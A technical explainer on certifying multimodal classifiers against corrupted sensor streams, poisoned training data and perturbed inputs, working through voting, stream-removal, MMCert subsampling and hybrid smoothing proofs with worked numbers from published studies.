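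Suppose five single-stream models cast three votes for "car", one for "pedestrian" and one for "cyclist", and each dissenter ranks "car" above the other's choice. If "car" loses ties, a plain vote can't certify it against even one corrupted stream, because an attacker can flip one "car" vote to "pedestrian" and tie the two at 2 to 2. In a run-off, "car" still reaches the second round after this attack and beats "pedestrian" 3 to 2, compared with 4 to 1 before it.

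An attacker can change the result of a run-off either by getting two rivals to overtake the winner in the first round, or by getting one rival into the second round and making it beat the winner there. The certificate is a number of corruptions too small for either attack to succeed. With only two labels, the run-off is identical to a plain vote.

In ablation, one base model learns from all the streams. If a microphone delivered tampered audio throughout training data collection, that audio can also affect how the model processes the camera and LiDAR streams. The ablation certificate does not limit that damage.

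In feature partition aggregation, only the audio model receives audio. If training is deterministic, corrupting the audio training data leaves the other models unchanged, so a corrupted microphone still changes at most one vote. A stream corrupted both in training and in use counts only once against the attacker's budget. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a sensor network in which one compromised sensor alters every training example, whereas certified defenses against poisoned examples usually tolerate poisoning in well under 1% of the training examples.

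The guarantee assumes clean training labels, although the paper also gives a version for altered labels. For streams, it also requires that no two models start from a shared pretrained network that learned from the corrupted stream, because that stream could then affect more than one vote.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two datasets of small images and two tabular datasets, and compared it with the best available version of randomized ablation. The tabular tasks were to predict temperature from features such as date and location (Weather) and to predict house prices (Ames). A prediction counted as correct if it was within 3°C of the actual temperature or within 15% of the actual price.

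| Dataset | Inputs (pixels or features) | Median certified, feature partition | Median certified, ablation | Time per certificate, feature partition | Time per certificate, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,024 | 13 | 10 | 7.3 ms | 5.4 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 12 | 10 | 2.9 ms | 0.68 s |
| Weather | 128 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 ms | 0.31 s |
| Ames | 352 | 3 | 1 | 0.35 ms | 0.38 s |

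The medians are the number of corrupted inputs that half the test predictions can withstand. Feature partition certifies faster because it runs between 21 and 115 small models once each, while ablation needs up to 100,000 ablated copies of each input. When the two methods were set to the same median, feature partition was also more accurate on unattacked data, for example 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10. Part of its advantage on tabular data comes from using decision trees, which ablation generally can't use, but it still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models. Training was about ten times slower than ablation's for images and much faster for tabular data.

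For 35.1% of the Weather predictions, the certificate covers seven corrupted features. The training set has more than three million rows, so an attacker could have altered about 21 million values without changing the prediction.

None of these datasets consists of separate sensor streams, so the medians don't carry over directly to corrupted streams. For the tabular datasets, Hammoudeh and Lowd assigned features to models at random. If one weather station supplied ten of the features, corrupting it could reach ten models, far more than the four covered by a median certificate. A designer worried about hijacked sensors has to put all the features from one sensor in the same group, which limits the number of votes to the number of sensors.

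### Removing streams twice

Voting over single streams discards any information that appears only when streams are combined. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives the base model much more of the input. It defends against a sticker of known maximum size at an unknown position in an image. The method masks the image in one place at a time, with the masks spaced so that at least one hides the sticker completely, and then uses pairs of masks to decide which answer to trust.

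The proof requires only that some mask hides everything the attacker altered and that the base model is correct under every pair of masks. Both conditions make sense for streams if each mask removes one whole stream. The procedure for one corrupted stream is as follows.

1. Remove each stream in turn and run the base model on the remaining M − 1. If all M answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, note the majority answer. For each answer that differs from it, go back to the copy that produced it and remove each of the other streams as well. If the base model gives the same answer every time, return it.
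3. If no dissenting answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

If the base model labels the clean input correctly after any one or any two streams are removed, then corrupting a single stream cannot change the procedure's answer. To prove this, let c be the corrupted stream and y the correct label. Any copy without c is unaffected by the attack, so the base model labels it y.

Step 1 can't return a wrong answer, because the copy without c gives y, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong answer. Step 2 can't either. A wrong dissenting answer must come from a copy that still contains c, and removing c from that copy gives y, so the answer fails its test. Step 3 could return a wrong answer only if the majority were wrong. In that case the copy without c would be a dissenter, and every further removal from it would also give y, so step 2 would already have returned y.

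This procedure can return a different answer from a majority vote. Suppose there are three streams, the road is blocked, and an attacker has corrupted the camera so strongly that any model that uses it predicts "clear". The prediction is "clear" without the LiDAR, "clear" without the radar, and "blocked" without the camera, so a majority vote would return "clear". The procedure instead checks the differing prediction by keeping the camera out and also removing first the LiDAR, then the radar in its place. The radar alone and the LiDAR alone both give "blocked", so the procedure returns "blocked".

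To handle s corrupted streams, the defense removes s streams at a time. The base model must classify the input correctly after any two such removals, which can leave as few as M − 2s streams. By the impossibility argument, no defense can certify every input unless every set of M − 2s streams is enough to determine the class.

As with voting, the designer should train the base model on incomplete inputs, in this case with one or two streams removed. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) does the equivalent for images by masking every training picture. The paper leaves the procedure and the check unchanged, so the proof still holds for the retrained model.

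### What each method leaves the base model

For five streams, one of them corrupted, the three approaches compare like this.

| Method | Streams the base model sees | Correct answers needed to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over single streams | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Vote over pairs | 2 | 10 of 10 |
| Two removals | 3 or 4 | 15 of 15 |

With five streams, a majority vote over triples can't certify an answer against one corrupted stream, because that stream appears in six of the ten triples. A procedure that removes one stream and then a second can still use triples, because it looks for an answer that stays the same whichever second stream it removes, regardless of how many triples contain the corrupted stream.

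Requiring 15 correct answers is not necessarily stricter than requiring four out of five. Suppose there are two classes and the base model takes a majority vote among the streams it sees. If four of the five streams are right, every triple contains at least two of those four, and every set of four contains at least three. All 15 answers are then correct, so two removals certify the input, as the single-stream vote does. A base model that also combines information across streams can certify inputs on which the single-stream vote fails.

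With three streams, removing two leaves the base model only one, so it loses the advantage of comparing streams. It needs at least four streams to always have two to compare. Even then, every pair must be enough by itself for a correct prediction, which rules out tasks where the evidence is in one particular pair.

Delattre and colleagues found that voting works poorly on such tasks. They took about 100 hateful memes that their safety filter had flagged correctly and applied random subsampling, as MMCert does. They could not certify any of the memes, whether each copy kept half of the text and half of the image or all of one and a fifth of the other.

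### Streams that are each 80% accurate

Suppose there are two classes and each stream has its own model, which is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The voting model with three streams is right when at least two of these models are, which happens with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%. The correct answer can be certified against one corrupted stream only when all three are right, which has probability 0.8³ = 51.2%.

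With five streams, at least three are right 94.2% of the time and at least four are right 73.7% of the time. Seven streams, where a 5-to-2 vote is enough, do even better.

| Streams | Clean accuracy | Certified, one corrupted | Certified, two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 73.7% | 32.8% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 85.2% | 57.7% |

A model with three streams certifies far fewer inputs than a single stream classifies correctly. Each stream would need to be about 93% accurate for the model to certify 80% of inputs. Removing two streams gives the same figures if the base model takes a majority vote, so any improvement has to come from a base model that combines streams better than a majority vote does.

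The accuracies in the table assume that the streams' errors are independent, though the certificates do not. Real sensors tend to fail together, for instance at night or in heavy rain. Suppose each stream is right 50% of the time on a hard quarter of the inputs and 90% of the time on the rest, which still averages 80%. With five streams, clean accuracy falls from 94.2% to 86.9%, while certified accuracy against one corrupted stream stays almost unchanged at 73.6%. With three streams, clean accuracy falls to 85.4% and certified accuracy rises to 57.8%.

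A three-stream certificate requires all three streams to agree, so certified accuracy can be higher when their errors fall on the same inputs. If each stream is 80% accurate and all three fail on exactly the same inputs, clean and certified accuracy are both 80%. If no two streams ever fail on the same input, their vote is always right on clean inputs, but one of the three is wrong on 60% of inputs, so only 40% can be certified. A tester therefore can't work out certified accuracy from the accuracy of each stream, and has to run all the models on the same inputs and count how often all three are right.

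### Evidence from real streams

The published certificates for multimodal models address attackers other than those who corrupt whole streams. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey lists MMCert as the certified defense for multimodal perception. MMCert measures corruption by the number of altered elements and was tested on two tasks. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies the fusion of two sensors, camera and LiDAR, but only against a defined family of transformations. Existing experiments on three or more streams measure accuracy but do not prove robustness.

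The most informative study is *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022). They attacked one of three streams in three tasks: recognizing actions in kitchen videos, detecting objects in driving scenes, and judging sentiment in film reviews. The changes were small, at most 8 to 16 brightness steps out of 256 in the images, so an attacker who could replace the whole stream could do at least as much damage.

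One of their baselines trains a model for each stream and averages the scores. Without an attack, it identified the kitchen action 27.6% of the time, among thousands of possible combinations of verb and noun. An attack on any one of the three streams reduced this to 0.0%, because one corrupted stream can produce a score so extreme that it outweighs the others. The certificates above instead count each model's answer as one vote, however confident it is, and their proofs fail without that limit.

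Yang and colleagues also trained models that leave out the attacked stream, which assumes the defender knows which stream that is. These models' performance is roughly the best any defense could hope for, because an attacker can always blank the stream.

| Task | All three streams, no attack | Without the stream that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, accuracy | 30.2% | 21.9% (no video frames) |
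| Cars in driving scenes, average precision | 93.5% | 90.4% (no colour image) |
| Sentiment, two classes, accuracy | 79.8% | 69.8% (no text) |

Certified accuracy against one corrupted stream is therefore unlikely to exceed about 22% for the actions or 70% for the sentiment. With three streams it is probably much lower, because each stream must also be sufficient on its own. Chance is 50% on the sentiment task, and Yang and colleagues note that text carries most of the information about sentiment. Their defense, a network trained to detect the stream that disagrees with the others, has no certificate and reached 16.8% on the actions when they attacked the video frames.

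The driving data look the most promising, because performance drops little when any one stream is left out. But the three streams are a colour image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map computed from a pair of cameras. An attacker who controls the camera behind the colour image may corrupt the second depth map too, and no certificate covers two corrupted streams out of three. The kitchen data have the same weakness, as the "motion" stream is computed from video. The stream budget should reflect how many streams a single attack can reach, so inputs that depend on one sensor should count as one stream.

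*Malformer* (2026) detects malicious software from four streams: text, a graph, an image and audio. Removing the audio lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points to 94.2%, and removing the graph as well lowered it to 88.4%. Certifying against one corrupted stream by removing two at a time could therefore cover at most 88.4% of inputs, and probably fewer, because removing other pairs causes errors on different inputs. All four streams also describe the same program, so a malware author who rewrites it may change all of them.

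*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) slightly altered one randomly chosen view in data with several views per example. On the PIE benchmark, its own method kept 89.0% accuracy, while one comparison method fell to 11.3%. Every method lost accuracy as more views were attacked.

A certified figure for any of these systems would take little computing. With five streams, the two-removal check takes 15 runs of the base model per test input, and the tester records whether all 15 answers are correct. With four streams, it takes 10 runs.

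## Certifying against a few corrupted elements in every stream

MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, certifies predictions against an attacker who can corrupt up to r_i elements in each stream i. No stream has to be fully clean, but almost all the elements in each stream must be.

### Sampling each stream separately

To make one partial copy, the voting model picks k_i elements at random from each stream i and blanks out the rest. The picks in different streams are independent.

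Wang and colleagues test two systems, one of which recognizes a speaker's emotion from a 3.6-second clip with 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples. Each copy keeps five frames and 1,000 audio samples, so the base model predicts the emotion from 4.6% of the video and 1.3% of the audio.

### The theorem for altered elements

A copy escapes the attack only if it contains no altered element from any stream. Because the picks are independent, the chances for the separate streams multiply, and the overlap is

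overlap = C(n_1 − r_1, k_1)/C(n_1, k_1) × C(n_2 − r_2, k_2)/C(n_2, k_2) × …

with one factor for each stream. As before, the vote shift Δ is one minus the overlap. The theorem guarantees the leading label if the vote margin is at least 2Δ (strictly more, if a tie might go to the rival). Wang and colleagues' full statement also contains two rounding terms, which are negligible here because the number of possible copies is astronomically large.

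Suppose the attacker alters eight video frames and eight audio samples. The five kept frames include no altered frames with probability 0.675, and the 1,000 kept audio samples include no altered samples with probability 0.904. The overlap is about 0.61 and the required margin about 0.78, so the leading label needs roughly 89% of the votes if a single rival gets the other 11%.

| Altered in each stream | Overlap | Margin needed |
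|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 0.503 | 0.994 |
| 12 | 0.47 | impossible |

No vote can certify more than eleven alterations in each stream, because at twelve the attack reaches more than half the copies.

A quick way to estimate such limits is to multiply each stream's budget by the fraction of the stream that a copy keeps, then add the results. The sum is the average number of altered elements in a copy, and it must stay below about 0.69 for any certificate to be possible. With eight alterations in each stream, the video contributes 0.37 and the audio 0.10, so one altered frame adds as much to the sum as three or four altered audio samples.

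The tester can use the same votes for every budget. If the margin is 0.78, those votes certify the label against corruption of eight frames and eight audio samples, nine frames and three samples, five frames and 19 samples, or 38 samples and no frames.

### Added and deleted elements

As in the single-stream example, additions only create new copies, and deletions only remove old ones. For additions, the margin must be at least the relative growth in the number of copies. This growth is the product over streams of C(n_i + r_i, k_i)/C(n_i, k_i), minus one. For deletions, the margin need only be at least Δ, with the same overlap as for modification.

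| Attack on both streams | Margin needed, eight elements each | Margin needed, ten elements each |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Addition | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Deletion | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The limit for additions is twelve in each stream, but deletions have no comparable limit. If all the copies gave the same label, the copies that remain after a deletion also give that label, so a unanimous vote holds as long as each stream still has k_i elements to draw from.

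For each stream, the proof uses only the number of original elements that survive and the total number of elements after the attack. It therefore also covers an attacker who modifies pixels in an image while adding words to a text, although Wang and colleagues tested one type of attack at a time. A certificate for a single stream already allowed mixtures of attack types. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classified objects from lists of 3D points by voting over small random subsets. It measured the attack as the larger of the point counts before and after, minus the number of points the two lists share.

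### Where the bound comes from

For any given attack, the possible copies fall into three groups. Lost copies contain an original element that the attacker altered or deleted, so the voting model can draw them only before the attack. Shared copies contain only untouched elements, so it can draw them both before and after. New copies contain an element that the attacker introduced, so it can draw them only after the attack. With eight modifications in each stream, lost copies make up 39% of the draws before the attack, and new copies make up 39% of the draws after it.

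The tester knows each label's share of the votes, but the proof makes no assumption about which copies those votes came from. In the worst case, every lost copy voted for the leader and every new copy votes for the runner-up. If the leader starts with 92% and the runner-up with 8%, a shift of 39 points leaves them at 53% and 47%, so the label holds. If they start at 85% and 15%, the same shift leaves them at 46% and 54%, so the label changes.

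The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, confirms that no other arrangement of the votes is worse. The lemma uses the ratio of each copy's probability after the attack to its probability before. A label with a given share of the votes keeps the fewest when its votes are on the copies with the smallest ratios. The ratio is zero for lost copies and the same for all shared copies, so in the worst case the leader's votes cover the lost copies first and only the remainder fall on shared ones. The same reasoning in reverse gives the most votes the runner-up can reach.

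When the attacker only modifies elements, shared copies are as likely after the attack as before, and the counting argument of the ablation theorem gives the same answer. But after ten additions in each stream, the original copies make up only 56% of all possible copies. A vote of 95% to 5% among them becomes 53.3% to 2.8% of the total. Even if the new copies, the other 43.9%, all count for the runner-up, it reaches only 46.7% and loses.

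Liu and colleagues proved that, for one stream, no tester who knows only the vote shares and assumes nothing about the base model can get a better bound. The same is true for modifications in several streams. A base model that voted for the leader on every lost copy and for the runner-up on every new one would reach the bound exactly.

### One certificate per pixel

The road model returns 465,750 labels, one for each pixel of the photograph. The tester could vote on the whole labelled image as a single answer, but if even one pixel's label changes from copy to copy, hardly any two copies give the same answer, and no answer wins a majority.

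MMCert therefore certifies each pixel separately, using the same copies for all of them. Each certificate rests on a random sample, so it has a small chance of being false. If the tester allowed a 0.1% chance for every pixel, a photograph could average more than 400 false certificates. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 0.1% equally among the pixels. Each certificate is then allowed about a two-in-a-billion chance of being false, so only pixels with extremely lopsided votes are certified.

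*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) presented a less wasteful procedure for single-stream models, which Wang and colleagues adapted. For each pixel, they find the smallest error probability at which the sampled votes still satisfy the theorem. The more lopsided the vote, the smaller this probability. They then apply the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the pixels from the smallest probability to the largest and loosens the limit as it moves down the list.

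Suppose four pixels have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.002, and the permitted error for the whole image is 0.001. Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.00025 and certifies only one pixel. Holm–Bonferroni compares the smallest with 0.001/4, the next with 0.001/3, the next with 0.001/2 and the largest with 0.001. The first three pass, so it certifies three pixels. The procedure stops at the first failure, and the model abstains on that pixel and any later ones.

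The looser limits are safe. Suppose m pixels are actually unstable. When the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m pixels remain in the list, so the limit is at most 0.001/m. Each unstable pixel has at most a 0.001/m chance of passing that limit, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.1%. Neighbouring pixels aren't independent, since they usually get the same label from the same copies, but the argument doesn't require independence.

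In Fischer and colleagues' simulations, the advantage over Bonferroni grew with the number of labels. Both methods apply the same strict limit at the start of the list, so if the sample is too small for even a unanimous pixel to pass, neither can certify anything. Fischer and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall suddenly for this reason when they asked for larger certificates without drawing more copies.

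Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, of which 400 show road. The model labels 380 road pixels and 570 other pixels correctly, and the tester certifies 340 and 540 of these. Ordinary pixel accuracy is 95%, and certified pixel accuracy is 88%. Wang and colleagues also report intersection over union, the number of correctly labeled road pixels divided by the number of pixels that are road or that the model labels road. This measure is stricter because correct labels on non-road pixels don't raise it. Intersection over union falls from 88% to 74% when only certified labels count.

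When the model labels the points of a LiDAR scan, an attacker can also change the number of labels by adding or deleting points. Wang and colleagues count every added point as an error and assume that every deleted point was certified. If the 1,000 labels in the example belonged to points, adding 20 points would lower certified accuracy from 88% to 86.3%, and deleting 20 would lower it to 87.8%.

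### The emotion experiment

The clips come from RAVDESS, a collection of recordings in which 24 people speak with acted emotions, with 60 clips of each person. The model chooses among seven emotions: calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. Wang and colleagues trained on 16 people and tested on the 240 clips of four others. The base model comes from *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data* (Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj, 2022) and gives the most weight to features on which face and voice agree. Wang and colleagues trained it on copies of the clips that kept random fractions of up to 5% of each stream.

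Their baseline is the randomized ablation of Levine and Feizi. They extended it to two streams by pooling all the frames and audio samples into one list of 79,488 elements. Each copy keeps 3,000 elements drawn from the whole list. They chose 3,000 so that both voting models had similar accuracy on unattacked clips.

When the attacker could modify eight frames and eight audio samples, MMCert certified correct predictions for more than 40% of the clips, while pooled ablation certified none. Guessing at random among the seven emotions would be right 14% of the time, but its certified accuracy would be zero because an attacker could easily change the guess.

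Pooled ablation scored 0% because of its setting, and would have done so with any base model. Its overlap against 16 altered elements is 0.54, so it needs a margin of 0.92. Wang and colleagues drew 100 copies, too few to establish that margin even if every copy gave the same answer. If each copy kept 2,000 elements, the required margin would be 0.67 and the pooled vote could certify some clips, probably with lower accuracy on unattacked ones. The comparison at eight altered elements in each stream therefore shows that MMCert tolerates more corruption at a similar clean accuracy, but the size of the gap depends on how many altered elements the baseline can certify against at its chosen setting.

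The main difference is in the audio. A pooled copy contains on average four frames and about 3,000 audio samples, so each altered audio sample appears in three times as many copies as in MMCert. The pooled copies also vary widely. About one in twelve contains at most one video frame, and the base model must then judge the emotion almost entirely from the sound. Wang and colleagues give this variation as the other reason for MMCert's advantage.

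Their results for an attacker who concentrates on the video support that explanation. With eight altered frames and two altered audio samples, pooled ablation has the larger overlap, 0.68 against 0.66 for MMCert. MMCert still did better at every ratio of altered frames to altered audio samples they tested, including this four-to-one ratio, so its base model must have voted more consistently.

With ten elements altered in each stream, MMCert's certified accuracy was 0% for modification, more than 40% for addition and more than 60% for deletion. These results closely follow the required margins. Certifying against ten additions requires a margin of 0.78, the same as for eight modifications, and in both cases MMCert certified just over 40% of the clips.

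The 240 clips show only four people, and an unusually expressive actor could shift the result noticeably. Chumachenko and colleagues averaged their own results over five divisions of the actors, while Wang and colleagues describe only one.

### The road experiment

KITTI Road, a benchmark recorded from a car, has 289 photographs with published labels, each paired with a depth image. Wang and colleagues trained on 231 pairs and tested on the other 58. Their base model uses the depth image to compute which way each surface faces, then combines this with the photograph. Each copy keeps 9,000 pixels of the photograph and 1,000 of the depth image, and the pooled baseline keeps a total of 10,000 pixels from the two images.

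Wang and colleagues let the attacker alter up to 25 pixels of the photograph and between one and four times as many in the depth image. MMCert did better than pooled ablation at every combination on pixel accuracy, intersection over union and F-score. They present these results as curves, without numerical values.

When the attacker alters equally many pixels in both images, the two methods have almost the same overlap, so MMCert's advantage must come from the votes. A likely explanation is that its base model sees 9,000 photograph pixels instead of 5,000, which helps it more than the missing depth pixels hurt. Variation between copies can't explain the advantage here, because a pooled copy keeps about 5,000 pixels of each image and that number typically varies by only about 50.

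Wang and colleagues argue that MMCert must be at least as good as pooled ablation because pooled ablation is essentially a special case of it. This isn't quite a proof, since the number of elements that pooled ablation keeps from each stream varies from copy to copy, and no fixed pair of counts reproduces that. But their experiments support the claim in every comparison.

### Unequal budgets

Setting a separate kept count for each stream is most useful when one stream is easier to attack than the other. An attacker gains more from altering a stream if the copies keep more of it, so the designer should keep less of the stream that is easier to attack and more of the other. Wang and colleagues tested this on the road data by keeping 10,000 pixels in total and varying how many came from each stream.

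| Photograph pixels kept | Depth pixels kept | Margin needed, 10 photograph and 10 depth pixels altered | Margin needed, 10 photograph and 40 depth pixels altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

With equal budgets, the three divisions need the same margin, and Wang and colleagues found that they performed similarly. When the attacker could alter more of the depth image, the division that kept nine times as many photograph pixels as depth pixels did best, and its lead grew as the budgets became more unequal. One sentence in the paper reverses this ratio, giving it as k_2 = 9k_1, but the setting they tested, and the one their advice supports, is k_1 = 9k_2.

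The split of kept pixels between the photograph and the depth map has to suit the attack. If the attacker alters 40 photograph pixels and 10 depth pixels, a vote that keeps 9,000 photograph pixels and 1,000 depth pixels has an overlap of 0.45, which is too low to certify any prediction. For attacks that concentrate on the photograph, Wang and colleagues instead kept 4,000 photograph pixels and 6,000 depth pixels, which gives an overlap of 0.62 and a required margin of 0.76. They warn that accuracy on unattacked inputs limits how far the designer can shift the split.

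In the extreme case, the attacker can't alter one of the streams. That stream's factor in the overlap is then one no matter how much of the stream the copies keep, so the designer can keep all of it. For example, a system with a trusted LiDAR and an exposed camera could give the base model the full depth image and a few pixels of the photograph, and so retain some of the benefit of fusion.

### What the budgets cover in practice

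These clips have 22,050 audio samples per second, so eight samples last about 0.36 milliseconds, while eight video frames last a little over a quarter of a second. Even if the attacker leaves the video alone, no vote with these kept counts can certify against more than 54 altered audio samples, or about 2.4 milliseconds, and dubbing a single word into the clip alters thousands of samples.

In the road experiment, no vote can certify more than 31 altered pixels in each 465,750-pixel image, because at 32 the overlap falls just below one half. Thirty-one pixels are about one in 15,000, enough to cover a sticker five pixels high and six wide. If the attacker alters only the depth image, the limit is 322 pixels. Sato and colleagues injected at least 1,000 false points into a LiDAR scan from a moving car, and each point would change at least one depth pixel unless several fell on the same one.

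Certifying against a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels would limit each copy to 128 pixels of the photograph, even if the depth image were uncorrupted. Those 128 scattered pixels would give a base model very little information about a street.

These budgets are small partly because Wang and colleagues count single pixels and single audio samples, but their theorem lets the designer choose any unit as the element. If the designer divides the audio into 360 blocks of ten milliseconds and keeps five, this preserves slightly more sound than keeping 1,000 samples. The overlap against eight altered blocks is 0.89, nearly the same as against eight altered samples, but the budget covers 80 milliseconds of sound.

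The same approach works for stickers. If the photograph is divided into 1,035 tiles, each 25 pixels high and 18 wide, keeping 20 of them again leaves 9,000 pixels. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels touches at most 12 tiles. With the depth image untouched, the overlap is 0.79 and the required margin only 0.42. The theorem covers this case without change, but Wang and colleagues did not test tiles or audio blocks. A base model that sees 20 whole tiles may label the road much less accurately than one that sees 9,000 pixels spread across the scene, and its margin would then be smaller.

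Any such vote also requires the evidence to be spread over many elements. This is true of a road surface, which fills much of the image, but not of the hateful memes that Delattre and colleagues could not certify with this kind of sampling.

### A hijacked sensor

If an attacker replaces a whole stream, every copy that keeps even one of its elements contains something false. The stream's factor in the overlap is then zero, which makes the product zero however clean the other streams are. The required margin would be 2, but no margin exceeds 1, so MMCert gives no guarantee against a hijacked sensor. Certification also fails long before the attacker controls the whole stream. In the emotion model, altering 14 of the 108 frames rules out certification even if the sound is clean.

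MMCert can restore the guarantee only by keeping no elements from the exposed stream. That stream's factor is then one, and the certificate holds whatever the attacker puts there. An emotion model that keeps five frames and no audio could certify some predictions against up to 13 altered frames and arbitrary audio.

Chumachenko and colleagues measured how much each stream contributes to accuracy on this task, without an attacker or voting. Their fusion model was right on 81.6% of the clips with both streams, 72.8% with video alone and 58.1% with sound alone. They had trained it by blanking out or weakening one stream at random. Without that step, the same model was right on 76.0% with both streams, 22.8% with video alone and 18.6% with sound alone, so a designer who intends to ignore a stream has to train the base model to work without it.

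Ignoring a stream helps only if the designer knows which one the attacker can reach. For two streams, the impossibility argument rules out any better solution. With three or more, a designer could combine MMCert with voting over streams by making each copy from a few elements of one randomly chosen stream. The proof still applies because it depends only on the share of copies the attack cannot reach.

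Suppose an attacker replaces one of three streams and alters a few elements in each of the others, leaving 90% of the copies from each of those two clean. The overlap is (0 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6, and the required margin is 0.8. Before the attack, therefore, at most a few votes from the replaced stream's copies can have differed from the majority, and the base model has to recognize the right class from a small sample of any one stream.

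## Certifying small changes spread across a whole stream

MMCert gives no guarantee against an attacker who brightens every pixel of a photograph by one step out of 255, because it counts altered elements and this attack alters all of them. A certificate against this attack has to bound the size of the change instead.

### Voting over noisy copies

The usual measure of a change's size is its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.5. Turning a single white pixel black gives a length of 1.7, so a limit on length doesn't suit stickers.

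Gaussian smoothing, the original form of randomized smoothing, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. If the base model gives the leading label to a share p of the noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change shorter than the certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p), can take away that label's majority. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a label with 99% of the votes has a radius of 1.16, and a label with 90% has a radius of 0.64. The formula holds because the attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the leading label from its rival, and the attack shifts the cloud straight towards it. With 99% of the votes, the centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 standard deviations from that boundary, and the label loses its majority only when the centre reaches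 it.

Two streams of numbers need no new theory. *COMMIT* adds noise of size σ_x to the camera image and σ_p to the LiDAR points. Dividing each stream by its own noise level turns the pair into one long list of numbers with equal noise. A majority label then survives changes of length δ_x and δ_p as long as

√((δ_x/σ_x)² + (δ_p/σ_p)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

If the attacker can reach only the camera, δ_p is zero and the limit is σ_x × Φ⁻¹(p). The designer can therefore add more noise to the more exposed stream, just as MMCert keeps fewer elements of that stream.

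Text doesn't fit this scheme, because a token can't change by a small amount. A model that reads both text and images therefore needs two kinds of noise.

### Text and image together

Delattre and colleagues' hybrid randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image and replaces each exposed text token, with probability β, by a random token from the vocabulary. The base model labels each noisy image-text pair. The certificate covers an attacker who changes up to d text tokens and also adds a perturbation of length at most ε to the image.

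Separate certificates for the text and the image can't simply be combined into a guarantee against changes to both, because each assumes that the other input stays fixed. Delattre and colleagues illustrate the failure with a text of one symbol, a or b, where the attack leaves a as likely as before and makes b many times more likely. That is impossible, since the two probabilities must add up to one, but the argument works if a becomes less likely.

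Suppose the text is a, and the noise keeps it 80% of the time and turns it into b 20% of the time. The attacker changes the text to b, so the noisy text is now b 80% of the time and a 20% of the time. The attacker also shifts the image by a distance of 1, and the image noise has σ = 1. Before the attack, the leading label has 90% of the votes.

| Attack | Leading label's share in the worst case |
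|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Text only | 60% |
| Image only | 61% |
| Text and image | 32% |

Either attack alone leaves the label its majority, so both separate certificates are valid. Together the attacks can overturn it.

In the worst case for the text attack, all the copies with an a and half of those with a b vote for the leading label. In the worst case for the image attack, copies stop voting for that label once the image noise in the direction of the attack exceeds a threshold, which is the same for both symbols. The joint attack has a worse case than either, because the threshold can depend on the symbol. Copies with an a vote for the leading label until the noise exceeds 2.80, and copies with a b only until it exceeds 0.03. No combination of one rule for the text and one for the image gives this pattern.

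The tester could also chain the two bounds. The text attack leaves at least 60%, and applying the image bound to 60% instead of 90% guarantees 23%. This is valid because both steps use the same votes. The reverse order guarantees 15%. The joint calculation gives 32%, the best bound possible from the vote share alone, so it can certify some inputs that chaining can't.

### Finding the worst case

For each noisy text z, let p(z) be its probability before the attack, q(z) its probability after, and γ(z) = q(z)/p(z) their ratio. As in the proof for MMCert, the worst base model gives its votes for the leading label to the pairs whose probability grows least under the attack. A single cut-off t separates these pairs from the rest. For an image change of length r, the tester finds t from

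Σ p(z) × Φ( r/(2σ) + (σ/r) × ln(t/γ(z)) ) = p_A,

where the sum runs over all noisy texts and p_A is the label's share of the votes before the attack. The share that remains after the attack is

V = Σ q(z) × Φ( (σ/r) × ln(t/γ(z)) − r/(2σ) ).

In the two-symbol example, the ratios are 0.25 for a and 4 for b. The first equation gives t = 2.49, and the second gives V = 0.32.

With text alone, the left side of the first equation would jump each time t passed one of the ratios. p_A would usually fall inside a jump, so the tester would have to split a group of tied texts, as in a fractional knapsack problem. Gaussian noise in the image smooths out the jumps, so the left side rises continuously from 0 to 1 and exactly one t solves the equation. The formulas reduce to the ordinary Gaussian bound if the text doesn't change, and they approach the bound for text alone as the image noise grows without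 limit.

The whole procedure is short.

1. Draw noisy copies of the pair, run the base model on each, and compute a lower confidence bound on p_A.
2. List the text changes within the budget d.
3. For each of them, set r to the full image budget ε and find t by bisection, which means halving an interval until it is narrow enough.
4. Compute V for each text change and keep the smallest.
5. Certify the label if the smallest V is still above the decision threshold.

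Setting r to the full budget is safe because Delattre and colleagues prove that V never rises as r grows. Their appendix reverses the last comparison, certifying when V is below the limit. The main text gives the correct version to implement.

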